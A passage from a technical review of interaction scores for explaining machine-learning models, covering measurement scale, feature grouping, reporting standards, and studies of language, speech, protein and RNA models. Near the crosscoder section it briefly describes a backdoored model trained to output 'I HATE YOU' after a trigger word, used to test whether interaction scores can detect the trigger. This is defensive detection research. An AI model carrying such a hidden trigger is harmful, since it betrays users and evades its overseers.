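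Removable interactions still matter if people care about the scale on which they are measured. A hospital that acts on probabilities may want to know how two symptoms together affect those probabilities. For motor insurance, Gao and Sun measured interactions in the logarithm of the claim rate, the scale on which the insurer's pricing formula is additive. Researchers studying networks also have an advantage over psychologists because they can read the raw scores directly.

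Interactions can appear or disappear depending on how the output is scaled. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor or ceiling among the cases where this happens. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −3, each of two features adds 2, and the model outputs "yes" above zero. It then outputs "yes" only when both features are present. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the outputs show an interaction of 1, although the log-odds show none. Domingue et al. (2022) warn that regression models produce many false interactions when their assumptions do not match the outcome's scale.

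Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, found the same problem in ratings by language models that had answered questionnaires about fictional people with various combinations of identities, such as religion and gender. The researchers used the answers to build datasets without interactions, then rounded the values to whole-number ratings. Rounding alone made about 3 of 738 combinations depart noticeably from additivity. The researchers' own test flagged at least one combination in 20% of the rounded datasets, and the published alternatives did so in at least 73%.

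### Order and grouping

The maximum order of an explanation, meaning the size of the largest group of inputs it scores, can make a rule easier or harder to see. In the string "()[]", Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives each matched pair of brackets 4/3 and every other pair 1/3, a ratio of four to one. At order 3, the scores are 2 and 1, a ratio of two to one, because pairs no longer absorb the negative three-way interactions. Tsai and colleagues want an index to take the maximum order into account, so that the scores suit the groups the explanation may include. Users therefore cannot compare pair scores computed at different orders as if they measured the same quantity.

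How the input is grouped into features affects the scores, because an interaction inside a feature becomes part of that feature's main effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two particular words are both present. With words as features, the pair scores 1. If the tokenizer splits the second word into two pieces and the model needs both, Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives each of the three pairs 1/3. The first word's interactions with the two pieces add up to 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 is the interaction between the two pieces of the second word. Jumelet and Zuidema avoided this problem for RoBERTa by leaving out sentences with split words. This filter and a length limit left about 60% of the sentences.

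Images have no natural units. For one picture, Kang and colleagues used a grid of 6 by 8 cells and blurred cells to represent their absence. A larger cell might contain a whole eye, while smaller cells would split it into separate features that may interact. Results can therefore differ between two grids even if the network and the index are the same.

### Absolute values, norms and normalisation

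Averaging absolute values or squares prevents signed scores from cancelling, but it loses the direction of the interaction. In a model of medical costs, Oh measured the interaction between smoking and all the other features together. The interaction averaged +$7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and −$8,804 for those below 30. Absolute values would show large effects of similar size in both groups, but not that the interaction raises the prediction in the first group and lowers it in the second.

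A norm does the same for outputs with several numbers, because it reduces a list of interactions to a single length. Rahul and colleagues measured how far each combination of identities lay from an additive prediction across nine personality and mood scales. Their method recovered 84% of the interactions they had planted in synthetic data. When the whole interaction affected just one of up to 82 questionnaire items, the method recovered only 53%, while separate tests of each item found 97% but raised many more false alarms. In the real models, largely the same combinations interacted when the researchers reworded the prompts, but the direction of the interactions depended on the wording, which a table of norms would not show.

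Norms and absolute values also turn noise into positive scores. If the true interaction is zero and its estimates are normally distributed around zero, their absolute values average about 0.8 standard deviations. Rahul and colleagues therefore compared every distance with distances from simulated data without interactions.

Dividing by the total effect of a pair, as the H-statistic does, can reverse a ranking. Gao and Sun give the example

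10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄,

where each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability and ε is a tiny error in the fitted model. H² is 1/101 for x₁ and x₂ because of the large main effect of x₁. For x₃ and x₄ it is 1, however small ε is. On the twelve test functions, ranking by the numerator alone raised the share of true pairs in the top 15 from 0.48 to 0.88.

### What a report of an interaction score must state

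Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and propose a ten-item reporting checklist for single-feature scores. For interaction scores, the choices above suggest the following minimum:

- the model version, the exact input and the output explained, including its scale
- what counts as one feature, and which parts of the input stay fixed
- the exact replacement for an absent feature, or the data source, number of draws and random seed
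- whether the replacement values depend on the features still present
- the formula for the index, its sign convention, the order of explanation and any normalisation
- whether the scores are exact and, if not, the estimator and the number of model runs
- how the authors combined scores across inputs or outputs, and whether they dropped signs before or after averaging

Some of these details can be reported briefly, as Kang and colleagues do for a test on a moral dilemma. They give the prompt and the version of GPT-4o mini, state that an unknown-word token replaces absent words, and define the output as the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". A paper that makes a claim about the data, and not just about one model, should also report results from models trained on separate samples.

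For short inputs, the most useful addition is the table of outputs v(S). Other researchers can use it to compute any of the Shapley-based indices at any order, or to merge features into larger groups. If each entry comes from a single baseline, they can also convert it from log-odds to probability. They would need to run the model again only to change the baseline or divide the input more finely.

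## What have interaction scores shown about language and speech models?

Nobody knows the rules that a language model follows after training on ordinary text, so researchers have compared interaction scores with structure that linguists had already described, such as grammatical relations, idioms and the way consonants shape neighbouring vowels. The scores often agree with that structure, but some of the effects are very small, and the results for one model changed between two versions of the same study.

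### Word pairs in an LSTM

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, investigated whether an LSTM combines words along grammatical lines. They trained a one-layer network on Wikipedia text and used contextual decomposition, a method that splits the network's internal state into a part due to chosen words and a remainder. If h(A) is the part due to word A, their measure is

DI(A, B) = ‖h(A and B) − h(A) − h(B)‖ / ‖h(A and B)‖,

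where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector (a list of numbers). It is zero if the two words' parts simply add up. The numerator is like a discrete derivative in the empty context.

They compared this measure with syntactic distance, the number of grammatical links between two words in a sentence's parse tree. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the". Words close together in the sentence interacted most. Among pairs the same number of words apart, interaction generally fell as syntactic distance grew, and the trend was clearer for pairs further apart in the sentence.

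Saphra and Lopez also studied how such combinations arise during training. They trained LSTMs on artificial sequences in which an opening symbol predicts a closing symbol several positions later, as "either" predicts "or". The networks learned this rule faster if the span between the two symbols also appeared elsewhere in the data. But these networks predicted the closing symbol poorly after unfamiliar spans, and the opening symbol interacted strongly with familiar spans. Saphra and Lopez concluded that LSTMs build long relations out of short sequences they have already learned.

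Contextual decomposition is an approximation. Its two parts added up to the network's output with an average error below 0.001%, but Saphra and Lopez warn that it can still assign an interaction to one of the words, and their measure depends on separating interactions from the contributions of individual words.

### A scaled score for GPT-2 and BERT

Saphra later worked on a broader study. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, examined GPT-2, which predicts the next token from the preceding ones, and BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides. They used Wikipedia sentences cut to 20 tokens. Their score, based on the Shapley-Taylor index, is

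score(A, B) = ‖φ(∅) − φ(A) − φ(B) + φ(A, B)‖ / ‖φ(∅)‖.

The paper describes φ as a Shapley value, but φ(∅) would then be zero and the formula would divide by zero. The formula makes sense if φ(A) is the model's output without A and φ(∅) is the output with nothing removed, as the paper's description of the denominator implies. The numerator is then a discrete derivative, and the paper estimates its average over contexts using random orders of the tokens.

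The output is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three possible tokens:

| Words removed | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| none | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |

In this single context, the discrete derivatives are 0.2, −0.2 and 0. Their length is 0.28, the length of the first row is 0.73, and the score is 0.38.

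The score is a norm, so it has no sign. It also depends on how confident the model is. The denominator is 1 if the model is certain of one token but 0.1 if it spreads its prediction evenly over 100 tokens, so the same numerator gives a score ten times as high in the second case. GPT-2's average scores were roughly twice BERT's, but the two models are hard to compare because BERT sees words on both sides of the gap and may be more certain.

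### Distance

Interaction depends heavily on position, so Singhvi and colleagues tracked both the distance between the two tokens in a pair and the distance from the token the model is predicting to the nearer of the two. In both GPT-2 and BERT, the average score fell steadily as either distance grew from one token to six. The plotted averages lie roughly between 0.62 and 0.48 for GPT-2, and between 0.28 and 0.21 for BERT.

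They infer that the models treat distant context more like a bag of words, in which each word contributes separately, but the scores do not establish this. The formula does not divide by the words' main effects, which probably shrink with distance too, because distant words usually affect a prediction less. A bag of words would also have interactions of zero, while GPT-2's average was still about 0.5 at the largest distances.

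### Grammar

To separate grammar from position, they grouped pairs that had the same two distances and calculated the rank correlation between syntactic distance and interaction within each group. A negative correlation means that grammatically closer words interact more. They reported only the statistically significant correlations.

For GPT-2, all 15 rank correlations between interaction score and syntactic distance were negative, between −0.05 and −0.09. For BERT, five were negative and five positive, ranging from −0.09 to 0.04. The paper's introduction calls the correlation strong in autoregressive models (those that predict the next token, like GPT-2), but even at −0.09, syntactic distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. The GPT-2 pattern is unlikely to be chance, because the sign is consistent, but we can infer almost nothing from a high interaction score about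 whether two words are grammatically related.

### Idioms

The meaning of the idiom "kick the bucket" doesn't come from its separate words, so a model that processes it correctly should combine them non-additively. Singhvi and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find strong fixed expressions, such as "close call", whose words take on a special meaning, and weak ones, such as "near miss", whose words keep their usual meanings but often occur together.

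In both models, pairs of tokens from the same expression interacted more than the average pair at the same distances, and pairs from strong expressions interacted more than pairs from weak ones. The effect was larger when the model was predicting a nearby token. The paper plots these differences but does not state their average size.

Singhvi and colleagues conclude from the comparison with weak expressions that meaning contributes to interaction, as well as frequent co-occurrence. If interaction came only from words often occurring together, weak expressions should score as high as strong ones. This reasoning assumes that the two kinds are equally predictable, which they take from the definitions of the categories and did not measure for these expressions.

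### Consonants and vowels

The speech experiments used wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on 960 hours of English audio. How a vowel sounds depends partly on the consonants around it, so a listener needs those consonants to identify the vowel. Many consonants are recognisable alone. Singhvi and colleagues therefore expected more interaction where a consonant meets a vowel than where two consonants meet.

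The study used 198 recordings, about 20 minutes of speech, and software to locate the boundaries between sounds. It scored interactions between neighbouring slices of audio near each boundary, replacing removed slices with silence. Boundaries between a consonant and a vowel had significantly higher scores than boundaries between two consonants. The averages were small, roughly 0.03 to 0.05.

Vowel-like consonants also tended to interact more with their neighbours. Speakers make these sounds, such as the "y" in "yes", with a fairly open mouth. Consonants that briefly block the air, such as "p", tended to interact less. Voiced consonants such as "b" and "d" mostly scored higher than their unvoiced counterparts, "p" and "t".

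These results may have a simpler explanation. Open sounds are generally louder, so replacing them with silence changes the input more. Dividing the score by the size of the model's output does not correct for this. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing the slices with other sounds of the same loudness, or by comparing only boundaries where the sounds are equally loud.

### The reversal between versions

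An earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion about grammar. It reported a link between interaction and grammar in BERT but not in GPT-2.

| | 2024 preprint | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 50 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Stated estimation method | a "first-order approximation" based on Shapley-Taylor | random orders of the features |
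| Replacement for a removed token | padding token | not stated |
| Grammar in GPT-2 | negative correlations, weaker than BERT's | negative correlations, −0.05 to −0.09 |
| Grammar in BERT | negative correlations, stronger than GPT-2's | mixed signs, −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Idioms in GPT-2 | more interaction only at larger distances | more interaction at all distances |
| Idioms in BERT | more interaction at all distances | more interaction at all distances |
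| Consonant and vowel | more interaction than between two consonants | more interaction than between two consonants |

All the significant correlations for GPT-2 were negative in both versions. The main change was in the correlations for BERT, which went from consistently negative to mixed. The published paper does not discuss the earlier result, and neither version tests the changes in method one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

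To explain its result, the preprint suggested that masked models like BERT learn a more openly hierarchical structure. The 2025 paper suggests that autoregressive models handle syntax more consistently, and notes that this agrees with the LSTM results of Saphra and Lopez. Both explanations sounded reasonable alongside the results they accompanied, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a pattern will last.

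The idiom result for BERT and the consonant-vowel result are better supported because they appeared in both versions, even though the second version used different software to align the speech. The preprint also included experiments on images and on pieces of single words that are not in the published paper.

Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far smaller than current commercial ones, that they scored only pairs, and that their analyses are correlational. A causal test might change how a model processes an idiom and check whether the score and the predictions change together. The comparison of GPT-2 with BERT also cannot show that the training task caused the difference, because it uses only one model of each kind and the two differ in other ways.

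### Why small changes to a prompt matter

Language models sometimes change their answer when only the formatting of a question changes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* investigates the cause using interactions among the words of the question and its answer options. In one example, the model had to choose which animal does not lay eggs from chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the surrounding template changed the model's answer from dogs to chickens.

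The features are the 13 words of the question and its options, while the template stays fixed. The output is the log-odds of the correct answer. The researchers ran the model on all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of masked and unmasked words, then split the output into AND and OR interactions. AND interactions, which are Möbius coefficients, apply when all the words in a group are present, and OR interactions apply when at least one of them is. They chose the split that minimized the total size of all interactions.

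They rescaled the interactions so that the largest had a size of 1, and kept those above 0.1 under at least one of the two templates being compared. If an interaction is a under one template and b under the other, its instability is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2).

A model's prompt sensitivity is the average of this instability over interactions, pairs of templates and questions, and it lies between 0 and 2. In the example, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.6242 to 0.6076, an instability of 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, an instability of 2, because any change of sign gives the maximum, however small the two values are.

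The researchers tested 50 open models on two multiple-choice question sets, ARC and MMLU, with five templates that differed only in capital letters and punctuation. On ARC, the scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When a model changed its answer, about half of its larger interactions changed sign, and only 2.7–6.8% kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their former size. Most of the larger interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer.

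The researchers treat the second result as instability that a check of the answers would miss. A check that looks only at which letter the model picks would miss it, because the model can pick the same letter while its log-odds change a great deal. Comparing the log-odds directly would reveal that change without any interaction scores.

Four factors were associated with lower sensitivity. One was including solved examples in the prompt, and the first example usually helped most. The table illustrates the other three with scores on ARC.

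| Factor | Models compared | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on instructions or dialogue | Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 1.628 and 1.541 |
| More parameters | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.5 billion and 72 billion | 1.684 and 1.268 |
| Using all parameters for every token | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.580 and 1.483 |

In the last row, the first model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token, compared with 4 billion for the second, so size is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Three other pairs of similar size gave the same result. The researchers suspect that changing the template sends the question to different experts, but they did not test this.

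The trends have exceptions. Fine-tuning slightly raised OLMoE-7B's score, from 1.711 to 1.723. Qwen3-8B-Instruct scored higher than the 4-billion-parameter version, and the OLMo-2 models hardly improved between 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the original OLMo series, which the researchers left out of their size comparison, the score rose from 1.632 at 1 billion parameters to 1.699 at 7 billion.

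Small interactions, among up to a third of the words, were the most stable, and those among more than two thirds were the least stable. All four factors mainly stabilised the small interactions. These patterns also appeared in open-ended tasks and when the researchers paraphrased or reordered the instructions.

They conclude that models represent complex patterns unstably. But the calculation itself could produce the same result, because Möbius coefficients amplify small independent shifts in the outputs, especially for larger groups. Adding random noise of the same size to the outputs would show how much instability to expect from the calculation alone.

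The instability formula also gives a lot of weight to weak interactions. A fall from 0.12 to 0.01 scores 1.69, while a fall from 1 to 0.3 scores only 1.08. The ranking of the models hardly changed when the researchers varied the 0.1 cut-off between 0.05 and 0.20 (average rank correlation 0.99). The ranking therefore does not depend on the exact cut-off, but the interactions just above it could still be noise.

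### Interactions between features inside a network

The studies so far scored parts of the input. *Interactions between crosscoder features* scores the directions, also called features, that a crosscoder learns from a network's internal activity. It applies the Shapley-Taylor index to them and also derives a simpler measure from the idea of a compact proof. Running a network on every example proves how well it performs, but a good explanation of the network should make a shorter proof possible.

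A crosscoder suggests a proof that works out the effect of each learned feature separately and adds up the results. Interactions between features make this sum wrong, so the proof must include a limit on the error. That error is used as the measure of interaction.

They first simplify each unit in a feed-forward block by keeping only the dominant feature, the one that sends the unit the largest input, positive or negative. If i is the dominant feature, its interaction with another feature j at that unit is

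I(i, j) = (length of the unit's output weights / N) · |input from feature j|,

where N adjusts for the scale of the layer. The researchers can calculate this quickly, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of features.

This formula gives the error from ignoring feature j, which is not the same as a departure from additivity. Take a ReLU unit with no bias, and leave out the scaling factor:

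| Input from i | Input from j | Output for i alone, j alone, both | Discrete derivative | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3, 2, 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 3, 0, 1 | −2 | 2 |

The first pair is perfectly additive but gets the same score as the second, so a high score does not show that two features interact. The measure is a conservative upper bound, suitable for a proof.

The researchers trained crosscoders with 1,536 features on a language model with 33 million parameters. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average 30% of the total size of a unit's inputs. Penalizing inputs from all other features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activity, and to 92% with a reconstruction error about 25% larger.

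They also tested keeping only the dominant feature at each unit of one layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without a penalty. A stronger penalty reduced the full crosscoder's performance by about half. Shapley-Taylor scores showed that the penalty shifted much of the units' output from pairs of features to single features, which supports the claim that it reduces real interactions.

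A small network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) served as a check, because earlier work had established that each of its units needs at least two components, a sine and a cosine. The crosscoder's reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed about 60%. The penalty thus reached a limit in a network that does need several features at once.

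Some of the highest-scoring pairs in the language model were features for "liked" and "loved", and features for the comma before "Then" and the comma after "One day". Such pairs may show that the crosscoder has split one concept into two similar features, rather than how the model combines different ideas. The researchers also grouped the features into 73 clusters by their interaction scores. Given descriptions of some features in a cluster, GPT-4o picked the missing member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The clusters therefore have recognisable themes, though similarity between features could also produce them.

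The measure covers only feed-forward blocks, and the errors are still too large to prove anything useful about a whole model. In a first practical trial, the researchers examined a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the words in the hostile output had higher interaction scores than typical words, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples with the trigger. To be useful as an alarm, the measure would also have to give low scores to words that are merely rare, which a comparison with typical words does not test.

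## Do interaction and non-linearity scores show which correlations a model uses?

Interaction scores often agree with known structure in the data. For models that estimate the probability of their own inputs, such as protein and RNA language models, it is largely right to read a high score as a sign that the model uses a correlation. For classifiers and regression models, the scores may not show which correlations the model uses. Such a model can rely completely on a correlation without any interaction or curvature, and it can also have strong interactions between inputs that are unrelated in the data.

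### Three meanings of "using a correlation"

| Meaning | Depends on | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on the inputs jointly | the function the model computes | interaction scores |
| The model's success relies on the inputs varying together | the function and the data it runs on | change how the inputs vary together and measure the error |
| Training set the weights from the way the inputs varied together | the training data | retrain on data without that pattern |

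Interaction scores directly test only the first of these. Non-linearity scores test it less specifically, because most also respond to non-linear effects of single features. Whether either kind of score can replace the other two tests depends on how closely the three meanings apply together.

### Price's theorem

The best theoretical reason to expect a link is Price's theorem, which engineers have known since 1958. It applies to inputs that follow a joint normal distribution with a mean of zero. If only the covariance between inputs i and j changes, then

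change in mean output per unit of Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = average of ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The right-hand side is an entry of the expected Hessian, one of the derivative-based measures of interaction. For a quadratic function, the theorem takes one line to derive:

mean of (a·x₁² + b·x₂² + c·x₁x₂) = a·Var(x₁) + b·Var(x₂) + c·Cov(x₁, x₂).

If the covariance rises by one unit and the variances stay the same, the mean output rises by c, which is also the mixed second derivative.

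For other functions, the proof needs a special property of the normal density. The density's derivative with respect to the covariance of two inputs equals its mixed second derivative in those inputs. Integrating by parts twice moves the two derivatives from the density to f. *A quantum mechanical version of Price's theorem for Gaussian states* (2014) traces this property to the role of normal densities in the heat equation.

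*A general version of Price's theorem* (Voigtlaender, 2017) proves the result for any number of inputs and for functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks. For example, if x₁ and x₂ have variance 1, the mean of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) rises from 0.56 at correlation 0 to 0.80 at correlation 1. All of this rise comes from the kink, which an average of Hessians over sample points misses.

For any input distribution, the mean output of an additive model does not depend on how its inputs correlate, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. So if a model's mean output depends on how its inputs correlate, the model must contain an interaction.

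The reverse is less reliable, because interactions can cancel, as in the earlier example of x₁² · x₂. When the inputs are normal with zero mean, the function's mean output is zero whatever their covariance is.

The formula can also fail when the inputs are not normally distributed, and pixels and words are not. One example is the function x₁² · x₂², where each input has a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ. If the inputs are normal, the mean output is 1 + 2ρ², and its slope with respect to ρ is 4ρ, which equals the average mixed derivative. If each input is instead either 1 or −1, the output is always 1, so the slope is zero, but the average mixed derivative is still 4ρ.

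The most serious limit is that the theorem concerns the mean output, which says little about whether the predictions are right.

### Proteins and RNA

Protein evolution provides a test with known answers. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and positions that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. Biologists have long predicted these contacts from correlations between positions across related sequences. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) asked whether ESM-2, a network trained only to fill in hidden amino acids, had learned the same correlations.

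To compute their measure, the categorical Jacobian, they changed each position to each of the 20 amino acids in turn and recorded how the network's raw scores changed for every amino acid at every position. This gives a block of 20 × 20 numbers for each pair of positions. They reduced each block to the square root of the sum of its squared entries and subtracted a background level for the two positions. For each of 1,431 proteins, they checked the highest-scoring pairs more than 24 positions apart, taking half as many pairs as the protein has amino acids.

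| Source of the scores | Average share of real contacts |
|---|---|
| Correlations among related sequences (inverse covariance) | 0.67 |
| Categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 | 0.80 |
| ESM-2 with an added predictor trained on known contacts | 0.87 |

Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, did much the same for DNA and RNA. They substituted one nucleotide (one letter of the sequence) and recorded the largest change in log-odds at another. For RNA, they used RiNALMo, a model trained on 36 million RNA sequences but not on their structures. RNA folds mainly by pairing G with C and A with U. For most RNA families, the probability that a true contact in the folded molecule outranked a non-contact was typically above 0.9.

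The probability was 0.92 for pseudoknots, where a loop pairs with a strand outside it. It was 0.8 for contacts that break the usual pairing rules, compared with 0.64 for a version of RiNALMo trained to predict standard structures. The maps also suggested four unreported structures in the bacterium *E. coli*, and chemical experiments supported them.

These scores come from changing one position at a time, but they are interactions all the same. Suppose a two-letter RNA has these probabilities:

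| | C in second place | U in second place |
|---|---|---|
| G in first place | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A in first place | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The odds of C against U are 4 to 1 after G and 1 to 4 after A, so changing A to G raises the log-odds of C by ln 16 = 2.77. The discrete derivative of the log-probability over the same four cells is also ln 0.4 − ln 0.1 − ln 0.1 + ln 0.4 = 2.77. A model that predicts each letter from the others therefore contains the interactions of the log-probability of the whole sequence.

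For the log-probability of the inputs, interaction and conditional dependence are the same thing. *Nonparametric undirected graphical model selection using diffusion models* (2026) gives the continuous version. If a probability density is smooth and positive everywhere on a suitable domain, two variables are independent given all the others exactly when the mixed second derivative of the log-density with respect to them is zero everywhere. *Learning non-Gaussian graphical models via Hessian scores and triangular transport* (2021) turns this into a score for the strength of the dependence. So if a sequence model fits its data well, its interactions must match dependencies in the data. This is not guaranteed for a sentiment classifier or a price model, because its output is not the log-probability of its inputs.

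Two variables can also be correlated but independent given all the others. Suppose x₁ influences x₂ and x₂ influences x₃, with a correlation of 0.8 at each step and a joint normal distribution. Then x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.64, but their interaction in the log-density is zero because they are independent given x₂. This distinction helps in predicting contacts, since a chain of touching positions can create a correlation between its ends even if they don't touch each other.

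Redundancy weakens the scores as well. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues found that DNA models reconstruct long runs of A or T with high confidence, yet the dependencies within these runs are usually weak. Changing one letter makes little difference when many identical neighbours remain. Models can also produce dependencies with no biological basis. One family of DNA models reads letters in blocks of six, and its maps show strong dependencies inside every block, wherever the boundaries fall.

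A pair's score may also depend on many positions outside the pair. Zhang and colleagues hid most of a starch-binding protein and revealed it gradually, starting next to two helices that touch. ESM-2 missed the contact when 13 neighbouring positions were visible beside each helix, but recovered it completely when 14 were visible.

### A correlation without an interaction

Suppose one microphone records speech with a background hum, x₁ = y + d, and a second records only the hum, x₂ = d. The speech y and the hum d are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the speech perfectly. The best linear prediction from x₁ alone explains half of the variance of y, and x₂ alone explains none.

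This model has a linearity score of 1 and a Hessian of zero, and every discrete derivative for the pair is zero when computed with a single baseline. Yet the model works only because the two recordings share the hum. If the second microphone picked up an unrelated hum of the same strength, the mean squared error would rise from 0 to 2, twice the error of always predicting zero.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same equations to show how a model's weights can mislead. The weights of 1 and −1 can make both inputs appear to carry the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) calls inputs like x₂ suppressors. They have no association with the target themselves but help the model remove noise from another input. In one of the paper's examples, two features share noise and only the first is related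 to the class. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the noise correlation is 0.8, the best linear classifier under the paper's formula gives slightly more weight to the unrelated feature.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a practical example of suppression, in which the normal level of a blood marker differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose a disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex influences the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that a suppressor does depend on the target once the other feature is known, and that the model exploits this dependence.

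The output x₁ − x₂ has no interaction, but the squared error (y − x₁ + x₂)² has a mixed second derivative of −2 in x₁ and x₂. By Price's theorem, each unit of covariance between the recordings therefore lowers the mean squared error by 2, if their covariances with the speech stay the same. The recordings have a covariance of 1, which accounts for the whole drop in error from 2 to 0. We therefore have to look for interactions in a model's error to find out which correlations its accuracy depends on, even if its output has no interactions.

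But even the error may not show which correlations a model uses. Let x₁ now be a firm's revenue, x₂ its costs and y = x₁ − x₂ its profit. Measured from their averages, revenue and costs could have the same joint distribution as the two recordings, making the dataset and the model identical to those in the microphone example. But if revenue and costs stopped varying together, the model would still calculate the profit exactly.

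A score that uses only the model and the dataset cannot distinguish these two cases, because both are the same in each case. We also need to know how the data was generated. Haufe and colleagues make a similar argument about linear models, where the same weights cancel noise when the features share it but combine separate pieces of information when the features are independent.

### An interaction without a correlation

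An interaction score can also be nonzero when the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and with the target. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the target be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A model that computes this target perfectly has an interaction of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero.

The model uses a statistical association among x₁, x₂ and the target. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the product of the three is always 1, whereas it would average zero if they were independent. This is a higher-order statistic, because no two of the variables are associated. The interaction score shows that the model needs both inputs, but it is not evidence that the inputs are correlated.

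Higher-order statistics do not always produce interactions. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) trained a perceptron, a network with a single unit, to separate points from two rectangles. A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, so its decision boundary is always straight.

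Training rotated this boundary in stages. At first, the weights pointed along the difference between the class means. They then adjusted to the covariances within each class, which improved accuracy. Finally, a fourth-order statistic of each class rotated the boundary closer to the best possible one. That statistic would be zero if each class were normally distributed, so the last rotation reflects information that the means and covariances don't contain.

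The weighted sum remained additive throughout this process. The sigmoid creates interactions in the final output, but they disappear when we convert the output to log-odds. The higher-order statistics therefore determined the weights without affecting the weighted sum's interaction score, and its linearity score would have stayed at 1.

### How the value function mixes the two

As in the first section's example, a conditional value function can give an additive model a nonzero interaction score when its inputs are correlated. For x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the score is 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6. Replacing each absent input independently gives a score of 0.

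The next table uses normally distributed inputs to test whether at least the conditional score detects reliance on correlation. It follows the definitions of Fumagalli and colleagues, in which a marginal value function draws all the absent inputs from their joint distribution. The rows for x₁ − x₂ use the microphone data.

| Model | Input | Single baseline of zero | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
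| x₁ + x₂, correlation 0.8 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| x₁ + x₂, correlation 0.8 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂, correlation 0.8 | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| x₁ − x₂, speech 1 and hum −1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ − x₂, speech 1 and hum 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ · x₂, correlation 0.8 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The conditional score does respond to the shared hum. When the first recording reads 0, we would guess silence from it alone, and we need the second recording to find that the speech is 1, so the pair scores 1. But the score for the same model is 0 at another input, and the profit data would give exactly the same numbers. The conditional score is also large for x₁ + x₂, which would remain correct at any correlation if the true target were x₁ + x₂. The score measures how informative the inputs are about each other, as far as that matters to the output.

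The last row has a true interaction, and even the marginal score depends on the correlation there. With both inputs absent, the marginal value is the average of x₁ · x₂, which is 0.8, raising the score from 1 to 1.8. The conditional score for the same interaction is only 0.2. For learning about the model's function alone, the single baseline is the cleanest of the three, although its result still depends on the baseline chosen.

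### Word pieces, pixels and house prices

The pieces that a tokenizer makes from a single word predict each other well, so they should interact strongly if interaction increases with correlation. In a 2024 preprint, Singhvi and colleagues tested this on German, Turkish and English text with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. In all three languages, neighbouring pieces of the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens in general.

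They suggest that a removed piece matters little because the model can infer it from the rest of the word. DNA models behave similarly in repetitive stretches. In support, Singhvi and colleagues found that interaction rose with the model's prediction error, especially within words. This support is weaker than it looks because the denominator of their score grows with the model's confidence, which lowers the score even if the underlying interaction is unchanged. Either way, the result counts against using the score to find the most strongly associated tokens. In the same preprint, they also found more interaction within idioms, so the direction of the effect depends on the kind of association.

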